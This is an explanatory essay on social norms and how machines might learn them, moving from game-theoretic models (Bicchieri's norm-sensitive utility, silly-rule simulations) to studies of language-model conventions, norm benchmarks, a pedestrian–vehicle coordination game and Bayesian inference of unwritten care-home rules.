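A nurse may know that staff lower their voices after a death, but knowing the norm does not explain why she follows it. Game theorists answer that following it is her best choice, given what her colleagues do and expect of her. The same is true of each colleague, so none of them has a reason to stop. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which each person's choice is a best reply to everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such norms as resting on self-fulfilling expectations, because people who act on the expectations make them come true.

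### The problems that conventions and norms solve

The simplest case is a convention in Lewis's sense, such as keeping trolleys to the left of the corridor. When two care assistants meet, they pass if both keep left or both keep right, and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets 0. Both arrangements are equilibria. Anyone who switches sides alone causes a collision, so the home does not need to punish anyone to keep the convention going.

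The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in a 1977 book, studied situations in which self-interest pulls people away from the best joint outcome. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two nurses share a medicine trolley, and each decides at the end of her shift whether to restock it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the nurse in the rows:

| | Colleague restocks | Colleague does not |
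|---|---|---|
| **She restocks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **She does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever her colleague does, she gains 1 by not restocking. Her colleague can reason the same way, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Ullmann-Margalit argued that situations like this generate norms, backed by sanctions, that get people out of them. Here, a guaranteed penalty of more than 1 for leaving the trolley empty would be enough, because she would then do better by restocking whatever her colleague did.

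The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a norm's usefulness does not show how it came about, and that many norms are useless or harmful. Someone must also impose the penalty, but telling off a colleague is unpleasant, and each nurse would rather somebody else did it.

In 1986 Robert Axelrod simulated this problem with agents that varied in "boldness", their willingness to break a norm, and "vengefulness", their willingness to punish others at a loss to themselves. The agents ended up always breaking the norm and never punishing. When they could also punish those who had failed to punish, a rule Axelrod called a metanorm, the norm became stable. But punishing non-punishers also leaves the punisher worse off, which again raises the question of why anyone would do it. Metanorms also give newcomers more to learn, since rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies, according to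 *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*.

Fear of punishment cannot fully explain why people follow norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people often comply when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught.

### Bicchieri's conditional preferences

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposes that a norm changes what people prefer. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, she defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

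- **Empirical expectations:** they believe that enough others follow it.
- **Normative expectations:** they believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps would sanction them if they did not.

Some people find the others' expectations legitimate and need no threat. Others comply only if they might face a sanction.

Bicchieri's two conditions correspond closely to prevalence and normative demand in Malle's definition, but hers concern what people believe about the community, and those beliefs may be wrong. She cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A norm can survive this way even when hardly anyone supports it, as long as people keep their opinions to themselves.

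Like Southwood and Eriksson's, her definition covers norms that nobody currently follows. Restocking the trolley is a norm on a ward where every nurse would do it if she thought the others did, even though none of them currently does.

*Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) reviews experiments on these expectations. In one, Bicchieri and Xiao studied people dividing money between themselves and a stranger. They told some participants what earlier participants had done, some what earlier participants had said one ought to do, and some both. Either kind of message affected people's choices. But when the two conflicted, such as when participants heard that most people had been selfish but thought one should be generous, or the reverse, only the information about what others had done made a difference. Similarly, a staff-room notice about the duty to restock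 would probably achieve little if everyone could see from the empty trolley that others weren't restocking it.

Bicchieri and Chavez tested what happens when people can hide a norm violation. One player proposed how to split $10 with another, who could refuse. The options were $5 each, $8 for the proposer and $2 for the other player, or a coin toss between those two splits. Most participants believed that others would consider both the even split and the coin toss fair. When the other player could see that the proposer had chosen the coin, proposers chose it most often. When the other player could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, the most common proposal was $8 for the proposer. These proposers knew what others considered fair, so knowing the norm was not enough to make them follow it.

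### The trolley with a norm added

Bicchieri turns her account into a utility function, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso write out as

$$U_i(s)=\pi_i(s)-k_i\max_{s_{-j}\in L_{-j}}\ \max_{m\neq j}\left\{\pi_m\big(N_j(s_{-j}),s_{-j}\big)-\pi_m(s),\;0\right\}$$

Here $s$ lists what every player does, and $\pi_i(s)$ is player $i$'s material payoff. Player $j$ is whoever breaks the norm, $s_{-j}$ is what everyone else does, and $N_j(s_{-j})$ is what the norm prescribes for $j$ in that case. $L_{-j}$ is the set of cases for which the norm prescribes anything for $j$. The expression in braces is the amount that some other player $m$ loses because $j$ broke the norm, and the formula uses the largest such loss. The parameter $k_i \ge 0$ measures how sensitive player $i$ is to the norm.

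For the two nurses, the norm is to restock if the other one does. It gives no instruction to a nurse whose colleague doesn't restock. One nurse's utility, with sensitivity $k$, is then:

1. If both restock, nobody has broken the norm, so she gets 3.
2. If only her colleague restocks, she has broken the norm. Her colleague gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2, so her own utility is $4-2k$.
3. If only she restocks, her colleague has broken the norm and she has lost 2, so her utility is $1-2k$.
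4. If neither restocks, the norm applies to neither of them, and she gets 2.

When her colleague restocks, she gets 3 by restocking and $4-2k$ by not restocking, so she prefers to restock if $k>\tfrac12$ and is indifferent if $k=\tfrac12$. When her colleague does not restock, she gets 2 by doing the same and $1-2k$ by restocking, so she leaves the trolley empty however large $k$ is. If both nurses have a $k$ of at least $\tfrac12$, the dilemma becomes a coordination game with a good equilibrium, in which both restock, and a bad one, in which neither does. Their expectations determine which they reach.

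The function also shows how confident she has to be. If $p$ is her probability that the colleague will restock, then restocking has the higher expected utility when

$$p>\frac12+\frac1{4k}$$

With $k=1$, she must be more than 75% sure. Even with an enormous $k$, she must think it more likely than not. A home that wants full trolleys may therefore get further by making restocking visible than by appealing to people's consciences. (Bicchieri puts the threshold at one half in a similar example, but the payoffs she lists there, for $k=2$, give 5/7.)

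*Beyond Homo Economicus* criticizes theories of this kind on the grounds that people judge probabilities badly and have inconsistent preferences. A nurse, for example, does not calculate whether she is 75% sure. Bicchieri agrees that people mostly follow norms automatically, as default rules that a situation brings to mind. She presents the function as a "rational reconstruction", which requires only that people would act differently if their expectations changed. The experiments on dividing money support that weaker claim.

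The function itself has two problems. It uses the same $k$ for a person's dislike of breaking the norm and her dislike of being the victim, so it cannot describe somebody who resents being cheated but cheats happily. It also subtracts nothing for a violation that takes nothing from anybody else, because the expression in braces is then zero. Bicchieri counts rules of etiquette as conventions, which people follow without sacrifice. But people enforce rules about dress, food and greetings, sometimes fiercely, against those who would rather do something else.

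### Shared classification and punishment

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed a framework that covers such rules. In this framework, a group shares a classification of actions as punishable or not, and ordinary members enforce it by punishing violations, including those that did them no harm. Li and colleagues define a norm by the same two parts in *NormGym*. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules but enforcement depended on private individuals who chose to take part.

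The classification helps people coordinate punishment. A care assistant who objects to a colleague's conduct on her own may only start a quarrel, but if everyone on the shift objects, the colleague will probably stop. They all have to object to the same things for this to work, and with a shared classification, each of them can predict what the others will object to. This makes punishing less burdensome for each person, though the temptation to leave it to the others remains.

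In this framework, punishable actions need not be harmful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though they stress that such rules may mean a great deal to the people who have them. Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried over nine foraging trips. The men used only nine of the arrows and shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes his arrows much too long and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. A robot that learned to make only efficient arrows would break the same rules.

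### How a pointless rule can help a group

Suppose staff in the care home must wear their name badges on the left, though the side makes no difference to anyone's welfare. A new nurse who sees colleagues correct each other's badges still learns that people in this home speak up about violations, and she might infer that someone would also speak up about a skipped dose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model of this effect with groups of 100 members. In each interaction, the program pairs two members and picks a rule at random. One member is the potential victim, the other is a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break the rule. Some members are punishers, who punish every violation and lose a small amount $c$ in each interaction to signal that they will. The rest never punish. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the outsider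 obeys an important rule and loses 1 if the outsider breaks it, but she gets 0 either way if the rule is silly.

Members don't know how many punishers there are, but they revise their estimates after every interaction. They can leave the group permanently for a payoff of 0. Ignoring the signalling cost, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

Silly interactions come on top of the important ones and do not replace them. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, a member has on average ten interactions for each important one. She therefore learns about ten other members for each interaction in which she might lose something. The researchers ran 1,000 groups under each of several conditions:

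- **A settled group.** Sixty per cent of members were punishers, and everyone was fairly sure of it, as if each had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules taught them little they needed to know. As $c$ rose, the groups with the most silly rules shrank and collapsed first.
- **A false alarm.** The share of punishers was still 60%, but members had lost their confidence, as if each had met only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. With a low $c$ and 90% silly interactions, about three quarters of the groups still existed after 250 timesteps (each long enough for one important interaction), with 50 members on average. With fewer silly rules, the groups that survived lost most of their members first.
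- **A real decline.** Only 40% were punishers, so members did better by leaving. Groups with many silly rules broke up fastest.

In the settled group, the punishment cost $c$ strongly affects whether a member should stay. She is the victim half the time and gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average when she is, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 to her. If 90% of interactions are silly, a punisher loses $c$ ten times for each important one. With $c=0.02$ she loses 0.2, which is more than she gains, so she should leave. With $c=0.0005$, which the researchers also used, she loses only 0.005.

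In the false alarm, one encounter with a non-punisher lowers a member's estimate from 0.6 to 1.2/3 = 0.4, whereas in the settled group it would still be 0.59. A few unlucky encounters can therefore lead people to leave a group worth belonging to. Silly rules let a doubtful member wait and see, since she will lose almost nothing in most of the encounters she learns from next.

All this depends on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumption that a punisher enforces every rule. In a home where staff are strict about badges and careless about medicine, the badge rule would give the new nurse false confidence. The simulations cannot show how often real people who enforce silly rules also enforce serious ones. If they do, robots could weaken the effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether many machines that ignore silly rules would leave people with less information about how well their group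 enforces the others, but leave the question open.

Köster and colleagues found that a silly rule might also help by giving agents practice. They trained populations of 12 neural networks by trial and error, with eight at a time moving around a grid and eating berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target.

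Some populations had no taboo. In a second set, eating the poisonous berry changed the colour that other agents saw an agent as, and whoever hit a marked agent with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In a third set, eating one particular harmless berry had the same effect.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because it harmed them so long after they ate it. With a taboo, they first learned to punish marked agents well, and only then to avoid the berries that got them marked. The silly taboo gave them more chances to learn both, and populations that had it ate less poison. Some populations with only the important taboo went back to hitting unmarked agents, which lost the group 55 points each time, but populations with both taboos did not.

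The group's total score was higher with the silly taboo only in the middle of training, probably because punishing agents for eating harmless berries is wasteful. The advantage tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though it did not rise steadily with any of these. The published version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reports that the extra taboo improves overall returns.

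These agents earned 15 points for each justified punishment, so they never faced the problem Axelrod's agents faced. A night nurse who corrects a colleague gets no such reward. The simulations support the claim that enforcing a pointless rule can teach a group to enforce a useful one, provided its members already have a reason to punish. The researchers supplied the taboos themselves and say the next step is to study how norms emerge.

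Silly rules are also useful in research, because a machine cannot have learned an invented rule from its training data. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to test language models, as a later section describes.

### Conventions among language-model agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one way an equilibrium can start. In simulations, agents that suspect there might be a rule read too much into one another's behaviour and "discover" a norm that did not exist before. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli looked for something similar in groups of language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024).

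The experiments used a naming game in which a program pairs two agents at random each round, and each agent picks a name from a list of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent can see its own last five rounds, but the researchers do not tell it that it belongs to a larger group. Most experiments used 24 copies of a single model. The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

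Every population settled on one letter, and all except those running the oldest model did so by round 15. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. With only two letters to choose from, agents usually kept their letter after a match and switched to their partner's after a mismatch.

In one test, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose the letters Q and M about equally often. But after two mismatches in a row, it followed its latest partner to M 85% of the time and to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this led whole populations to favour M. A company that tested one copy of a model for bias could therefore miss a preference that appears only when many copies interact.

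Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. Among the models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without outside pressure. These models were old by late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the wide range is a reason not to assume that machines will change their conventions at the same point as people.

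Critics have argued that such results are observationally equivalent to data leakage, meaning that nobody could tell them apart from models repeating text about similar experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers the criticism but accepts that more work is needed. Leakage could plausibly explain why an agent copies its partner after a mismatch, but it is a less natural explanation for a preference for M over Q that appears only in the third round. The origin of the tendency would hardly matter for a home that runs several robots.

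These experiments produced conventions in Lewis's sense. The game awarded the points, and no agent made demands of another or punished another. The experiments so far do not show whether language models would develop norms that require them to give something up.

### Why anyone ought to comply

Suppose the night staff ignore call bells after midnight. They expect one another to do so, and they make life difficult for anyone who answers. Each of them therefore does best by ignoring the bells, which makes the pattern as stable as a useful norm like keeping the trolley stocked. These expectations and sanctions explain why the pattern lasts, but they give nobody a moral reason to take part. Bicchieri says that there are "lots of bad equilibria around" and that being an equilibrium does not make a norm good.

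Lahno argues in *Norms as Equilibria* that it seems impossible in principle to fully understand normativity, or the power of norms to motivate people, within a pure theory of rational choice. The trolley game may illustrate his point. A nurse whose $k$ is zero leaves the trolley empty and makes no mistake by the standards of the game, though her colleagues would say that she had let them down. The number $k$ represents how much a person cares about a norm, but not why she cares or whether she should.

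Bicchieri could reply that her theory is meant to predict behaviour, and that it does include an "ought", since people believe that others think they are obliged to comply. This is a good reply about prediction, but if every nurse believed only that the *others* thought restocking was a duty, the norm would rest on a mistake, like the one the Oregon landlords made. Ordinarily, some people must really think it is a duty, and the theory does not explain what they are thinking.

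Southwood and Eriksson's definition requires members of a group to accept the principle themselves. A later version, written with Brennan and Goodin, adds that a significant proportion of the group must know that others accept it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless rejects any theory that defines norms by individuals' attitudes and preferences, using Bicchieri's as the example. Disciplines have long disagreed about this. Ross, Stirling and Tummolini observe in *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* that economists often derive norms from individual preferences, while a broader tradition in social theory does not.

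A robot's makers can set its $k$ to any value, so they are the ones who need a reason for it to comply. The game-theoretic account can help the robot predict what the staff will do and what they will punish. If the robot also used it to decide which norms to adopt, it would learn to ignore the bells. To avoid that, its makers have to give it a standard that does not depend on what the night staff expect, such as what the home owes its residents.

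## Whether norms can be absorbed from human data without an explicit model

So far the robot's makers have had to write its norms down as formulas, commitments, instructions with intervals attached, or payoffs. A language model trained on a large share of what people have written may not need this. Nobody has to tell it to lower its voice near someone who is asleep, because that norm is implicit in many stories and complaints about neighbours.

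### The case for absorption

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view. It discusses a cleaning robot from a 2016 paper on AI safety, which had to throw away litter but keep anything that might belong to someone. Researchers then expected such a robot to maximise a reward, and a reward for a clean room is much easier to write than one that treats a sweet wrapper differently from a phone. A language model has already learned that people rarely come back for their wrappers, so its developers can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

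If machines could absorb norms from human data, designers would also not have to list the norms for every context. They could never list them all, because much of social life happens in situations that are each rare. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) add that someone must translate every norm by hand for logic-based systems, which has mostly confined those systems to simplified environments.

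Some norms, such as how far apart people should be in conversation, may be impossible to write down precisely. Japanese people sit farther apart than Venezuelans, with Americans in between. Members of the same community will give different figures for the right distance, or show it with their hands, but they largely agree about who is standing too close. Leibo and colleagues call such norms implicit, and use "explicit" for norms that people can state in shared language.

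In their model, a person decides what to do by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? A network like a language model answers each one by predicting how a text would continue. If $z_t$ is the text in front of the network at time $t$, including memories, observations and its first two answers, then it draws the action from its predictions:

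$$a_t\sim p(\cdot\mid z_t)$$

The medicine robot's text might describe it as a care robot on its evening round at ten to nine, with the resident asleep. In a likely continuation, the robot waits quietly and fetches the nurse. Nobody has set a penalty $\lambda$ for noise, because the model has no numerical reward to subtract it from.

Explicit norms affect the action as words in $z_t$, while implicit norms affect it through the weights of the network $p$, the numbers that training adjusts. A rule that a person recalls often enough gradually changes from explicit to implicit. Disapproval also affects actions through memory. If the robot remembers that a care assistant switched on a bedroom light, and then hears that the nurse told him off for it, adding the reprimand to that memory should make the robot less likely to switch on the light, even though nobody has reprimanded the robot.

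Written rules therefore still have a place in the theory. They matter most where no habits exist yet, as when somebody plays a card game for the first time. They can also supply context that a network lacks. A chatbot usually has no information about who is talking to it, where or why. Leibo and colleagues attribute much of its blandness to this and recommend putting more of the context into its instructions. If someone told the robot that a resident had died yesterday, it would probably lower its voice without any rule about mourning.

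This is hard to test as a theory of human behaviour. Leibo and colleagues accept that theories based on reward can fit the same facts, but argue that theirs is simpler. To show that it explains as much, they assume a network powerful enough to continue any description of a goal with the action that best achieves it. A network that powerful could reproduce almost any behaviour, so the theory rules out very little. A robot's makers only need to know whether the networks they can buy continue the text as the people in the home would.

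### What a written norm makes possible

Malle and colleagues argued in 2019 that a machine which had only learned to behave like people could not report whether it was silent because of a norm or out of habit. Language models have weakened this argument because they readily produce reasons for anything, though it is less clear that those reasons actually explain their behavior.

Leibo and colleagues describe some epilepsy patients in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters can prompt an action by showing one half a reason for it, while showing a different reason to the half that controls speech. When asked why they acted, the patients confidently give a reason that fits what the speaking half saw. Leibo and colleagues count this as evidence that people complete patterns. If a robot produces its explanations in the same way, the night nurse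 will hear a plausible reason for its silence that may not be the real one. A proof in defeasible logic, by contrast, lists the rules and facts that the program actually used.

Written norms are also easier to correct. In the theory, deleting a memory stops it from affecting behaviour only if the network has not yet absorbed it. Suppose the home decides that the robot should no longer announce its visits. If the rule is a line in a file, the manager can delete it, but if the robot learned the habit from years of recordings, somebody has to retrain it and check what else has changed, or add an instruction that conflicts with the habit. Leibo and colleagues expect that, in people, the implicit norm prevails in such a conflict when nobody is likely to object. If the same is true of robots, the added instruction might fail on the night shift, when fewer people are around to object.

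A designer who relies on a language model can still write norms down, for example in a chatbot's standing instructions or in documents it looks up as it works. These are easy to read and change, but there is no proof that the network will follow them. Other methods, such as training on chosen examples or on people's ratings, change the network's weights. In "constitutional AI", developers state principles in plain language and then train the network to satisfy them. People can read the principles, but they can't inspect the trained network in the same way, so they have to test whether it learned them.

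### Familiar norms in stories and videos

Researchers can check how much models have absorbed by asking about norms that nearly everyone knows. This line of work began with Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 collection of everyday rules of thumb. Chowdhury and colleagues tested five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, not cutting in line, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. They used GPT-4o to help write six versions of a short story about each norm and to turn the stories into four-panel comic strips. In some versions, a character follows the norm, with or without praise. In others, a character breaks it and is met with silence, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, someone also punishes bystanders for not objecting, which is Axelrod's metanorm.

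Five models answered eight questions about each story. They had to name the norm and whom it applied to, then answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone scolded the violator. They averaged 95.3% on the text and 83.6% on the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% on the text (three mistakes in 240 answers) and 92.5% on the comics.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that reported a violation in every story and answered "no" to everything else would get 75% of the yes-or-no questions right. The models' median score on the metanorm stories, across text and comics, was also 75%. A model would get that score if it identified the norm, its subject and the violation, but missed both the scolding and the punishment of the bystanders. The test shows that these models can name common norms and usually spot a breach, but not whether they would behave well themselves.

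Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoNormia*, came closer to testing conduct. They took 1,077 short videos filmed from the wearer's point of view and wrote 1,853 questions about what that person should do next. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wearer could step in to help, keep away, or get to dry ground first. A model has to pick the best of five actions and the best reason for it, and separately mark every action that would be sensible. The table gives the percentage of questions on which both the action and the reason were right, and a score for how well the marked actions overlapped with those that people had marked:

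| | Action and reason, no video | Action and reason, with video | Sensible actions, no video | Sensible actions, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 39.8 | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 45.3 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1 | 53.7 | 41.4 | 56.7 |
| People | | 92.4 | | 85.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the models on the main task but was still almost 39 points behind people. GPT-4o's results may be more informative, because seeing the video hardly improved its judgement of which actions were sensible. This suggests that it relied mostly on what people generally do and made little use of what the video showed.

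Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene. They relied on the reasoning that models wrote out for 100 questions, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers. But another result supports their conclusion. When they gave GPT-4o five worked cases from similar situations, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, whereas randomly chosen cases raised it only to 41.3%. Relevant precedents helped even though nobody had turned them into rules. A care home could keep a file of such cases for its staff to read and correct.

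Models may know most everyday norms despite these low scores. The researchers chose situations in which norms conflict, and they removed questions that a model could answer without the video. Everyone who checked the answers was from the United States, so some answers marked wrong might be good manners elsewhere. Both tests also used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The results fit a modest version of the case for absorption, in which models have absorbed common norms but often fail to work out what those norms require in a particular scene.

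### Three principles from 3,456 games

Neither test had a machine interact with people. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and machines interact in a simple computer game and concluded that absorbing norms from human data is not enough.

One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their straight paths cross. They can speed up, slow down or hold their speed, and a game lasts about six seconds. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gains 50. In a collision, both players lose all their points, plus a further 100 for the vehicle and 150 for the pedestrian. Both want to go first, but together they do best if one gives way early. The researchers recorded 3,456 games among 96 people, who never knew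 whom they were playing.

They then sorted the games by the players' combined score and looked for what distinguished the good ones. They found three principles.

The first is outcome predictability. A neural network trained on the games estimates, moment by moment, the probabilities that the pedestrian will cross first, that the vehicle will, or that they will collide. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy

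$$h=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If all three outcomes are equally likely, $h$ is 1.58. If one outcome has a 90% probability and the others have 5% each, $h$ is 0.57. In good games, $h$ fell quickly, and its total over the game usually stayed below 5.27.

The second principle, value alignment, is that one player should push ahead while the other gives way. Yang and colleagues measure it with an angle for each player, $\theta=\arctan(r_{\text{other}}/r_{\text{self}})$, where 0° is selfish and 90° is altruistic. In good games the two angles added up to about 90°. The sum was lower when both players raced and higher when both hung back.

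This measure has less to do with values than its name suggests. The two rewards, $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$, depend only on how far each player has travelled and how fast the player is moving. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the amounts by which the players' current speeds exceed the average, on a scale that makes walking and driving comparable. When we multiply the tangents of the two angles, the distances cancel:

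$$\tan\theta_1\,\tan\theta_2=e^{-(\delta_1+\delta_2)}$$

Two such angles add up to 90° exactly when this product is 1, or $\delta_1+\delta_2=0$. That happens when one player is as much above the average speed as the other is below it, or when both are moving at the average speed, perhaps straight towards a collision.

The third principle is advantage awareness. A player who starts closer or faster usually goes first, and the other yields. The vehicle also tends to go first when the starting positions are even, which the researchers attribute to its smaller collision penalty. They express this principle as rules of thumb instead of a formula.

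### Playing with and without the principles

Yang and colleagues put the principles into instructions for five small, fast language models. Each model took over from a human player at 6,924 recorded moments and chose speeds for two seconds, while the other player's recorded movements continued. With basic instructions that explained the game and told the model to maximise its own score, the DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models raised the estimated risk of collision above the human level without getting across first more often. With the principles added, all three brought the risk below the human level and still got across first about as often as people.

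The models were too slow to play live. The researchers therefore trained small networks to copy the decisions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had made under four sets of instructions: the basic ones, a version that told it to predict the other player's intentions first, a version that told it to fear collisions, and the three principles. Then 24 new people played 72 games each, 18 against each network. The reported percentages imply these combined scores for the network and its human partner:

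| Instructions behind the network | Combined score (pairs of people = 100) |
|---|---|
| Basic | about 37 |
| Predict the other player first | 95 |
| Fear collisions | 128 |
| Three principles | 143 |

With the principles, the combined score was nearly four times the basic one and 43% above that of human pairs. The people benefited most, averaging 68 points against this network, compared with about 42 for a player in a human pair. The network averaged about 52.

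To test whether a network could absorb norms from human data, the researchers also trained four networks to imitate the human players, using all the games or only the better ones. In a tournament among the programs, none of the four performed as well as the network based on the principles. The one trained on only the best games did worse than the other three, probably because its data included no examples of players recovering from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that a machine cannot learn the logic of human coordination by imitating people's movements.

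That conclusion is too strong. The imitators were small networks trained only on decisions from this game, and they played other programs, never people. They had none of the general knowledge that Leibo and colleagues rely on. The language models had more of it, but the researchers chose lightweight ones for speed, so the poor results under the basic instructions are weak evidence about the largest models.

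The winning network had also absorbed its principles. Its inputs were the players' positions and speeds, the time and its own role, without any entropy, angles or text. Stating the principles helped to produce good examples for the network to copy, but it then played without them. This is good evidence for using explicit norms in training, but much weaker evidence for keeping them in the finished machine. The network also has no explicit rule that someone could look up to find out why it braked.

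### Social norms or good advice

The principles may also have worked just because they are good advice for this game. The researchers found them by asking what high-scoring games had in common, so we would expect them to raise scores whether or not they are norms. Nobody in the experiment demanded anything of another player or objected to a violation, so the study offers no evidence of normative demand. Under one principle, the vehicle could be more assertive and the pedestrian should yield. This makes sense when the pedestrian loses more points in a collision, but many traffic codes require drivers to give way at a crossing.

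An experiment on the separate principles supports the same conclusion. When a network played against a copy of itself, it did badly unless it had learned advantage awareness. Two identical players need some way to settle who goes first, and a head start is enough. In Lewis's terms this is a convention, which people can follow without anyone insisting on it.

Instructions to fear collisions were enough for the cautious network to beat human pairs by about 28%, and they produced roughly 85% of the improvement that the three principles made over the basic instructions. The remaining gain might come from extra information, since only the instructions with the principles included running values for the entropy and the angles, and they also specified whether the model had an opening advantage and should accelerate.

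Yang and colleagues report that the principles also helped when added as rewards for agents that learned by trial and error. These agents had fewer collisions than agents trained on the basic reward. But the new reward also gave agents credit for the other player's expected score and doubled the penalty for collision risk, and those two changes alone might explain the improvement.

A fairer test of the instructions would give every model the same running values and the same opening advice. One version would present the principles as what people expect of one another, and another would present them as tips for a high score. If models did equally well with both versions, then presenting the principles as norms would not have improved their performance.

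To test whether a machine has learned a norm, researchers would need a case where the norm and the best general strategy lead to different actions. They could let one group of players settle into the custom that pedestrians go first and another into the custom that vehicles do, with identical payoffs and equal penalties for a collision. Letting players give up a few points to complain would show whether they demanded the custom or only expected it. General advice about crossing should help a machine about equally in both groups, but a machine that had learned the first group's norm should do well there and draw complaints in the second. Researchers could then give a large language model recordings of one group's games, without stating any principles, and see whether it learned the custom.

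## Whether a machine can learn a group's unfamiliar norms by taking part

Suppose the care home has a fifth rule that nobody gave the robot, which is that no one enters the lounge after eight. The rule may have started with a resident who liked to sit there alone and has since died. It isn't in any training data, and the staff might not think to mention it.

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell say that an outsider can learn a group's unwritten norms only by asking or by observing what people avoid and punish. They call this ability normative competence. A machine has it if it can detect social sanctions, identify the behaviour that drew them, and adjust what it does next. This section is mostly about learning from people's behaviour, since an earlier one covered learning from what they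 say.

### Reasoning from what everyone does

A nurse who stays out of the lounge may be following a rule, or she may just prefer the staff room. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, suggest that people tell these apart by assuming that a norm constrains everyone in the same setting, while preferences belong to individuals. Behavior shared by many people is therefore better evidence of a norm than anything one person does.

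Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. If $N$ is the claim that the norm exists and $o$ is an observation, then

$$\frac{P(N\mid o)}{P(\neg N\mid o)}=\frac{P(N)}{P(\neg N)}\times\frac{P(o\mid N)}{P(o\mid\neg N)}$$

The left side is the odds that the norm exists, given the observation. The last fraction is the probability of the observation if the norm exists, divided by the probability if it doesn't exist. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the lounge rule exists. It assumes people stay out 95% of the time if there is a rule and 70% of the time if there isn't.

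1. The starting odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
2. Each person who stays out multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Ten people multiply them by about 21, which gives odds of 5.3 and a probability of 0.84.
3. A care assistant then walks in and nobody objects. Suppose staff punish four violations in five. If the rule exists, the chance of an unpunished entry is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.30. The odds shrink by a factor of 30, to 0.18, and the probability drops to 0.15.

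The entry alone would have lowered the probability to 0.47, so slightly less than half of the last drop comes from the silence. If a nurse had told the assistant off, the violation would have strengthened the robot's belief in the rule. Suppose that when there is no rule, one entry in a hundred still draws a telling-off for some unrelated reason. A telling-off would then multiply the odds by 13, which is more than eight people staying out would, and raise the probability to 0.99.

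The example assumes that the ten people had separate reasons for staying out. If the heating in the lounge had failed, they would all have had the same reason, and their choices would count for little more than one observation. The example also assumes that somebody saw the assistant go in. If nobody did, the silence is not evidence, and the robot should leave its estimate at 0.47.

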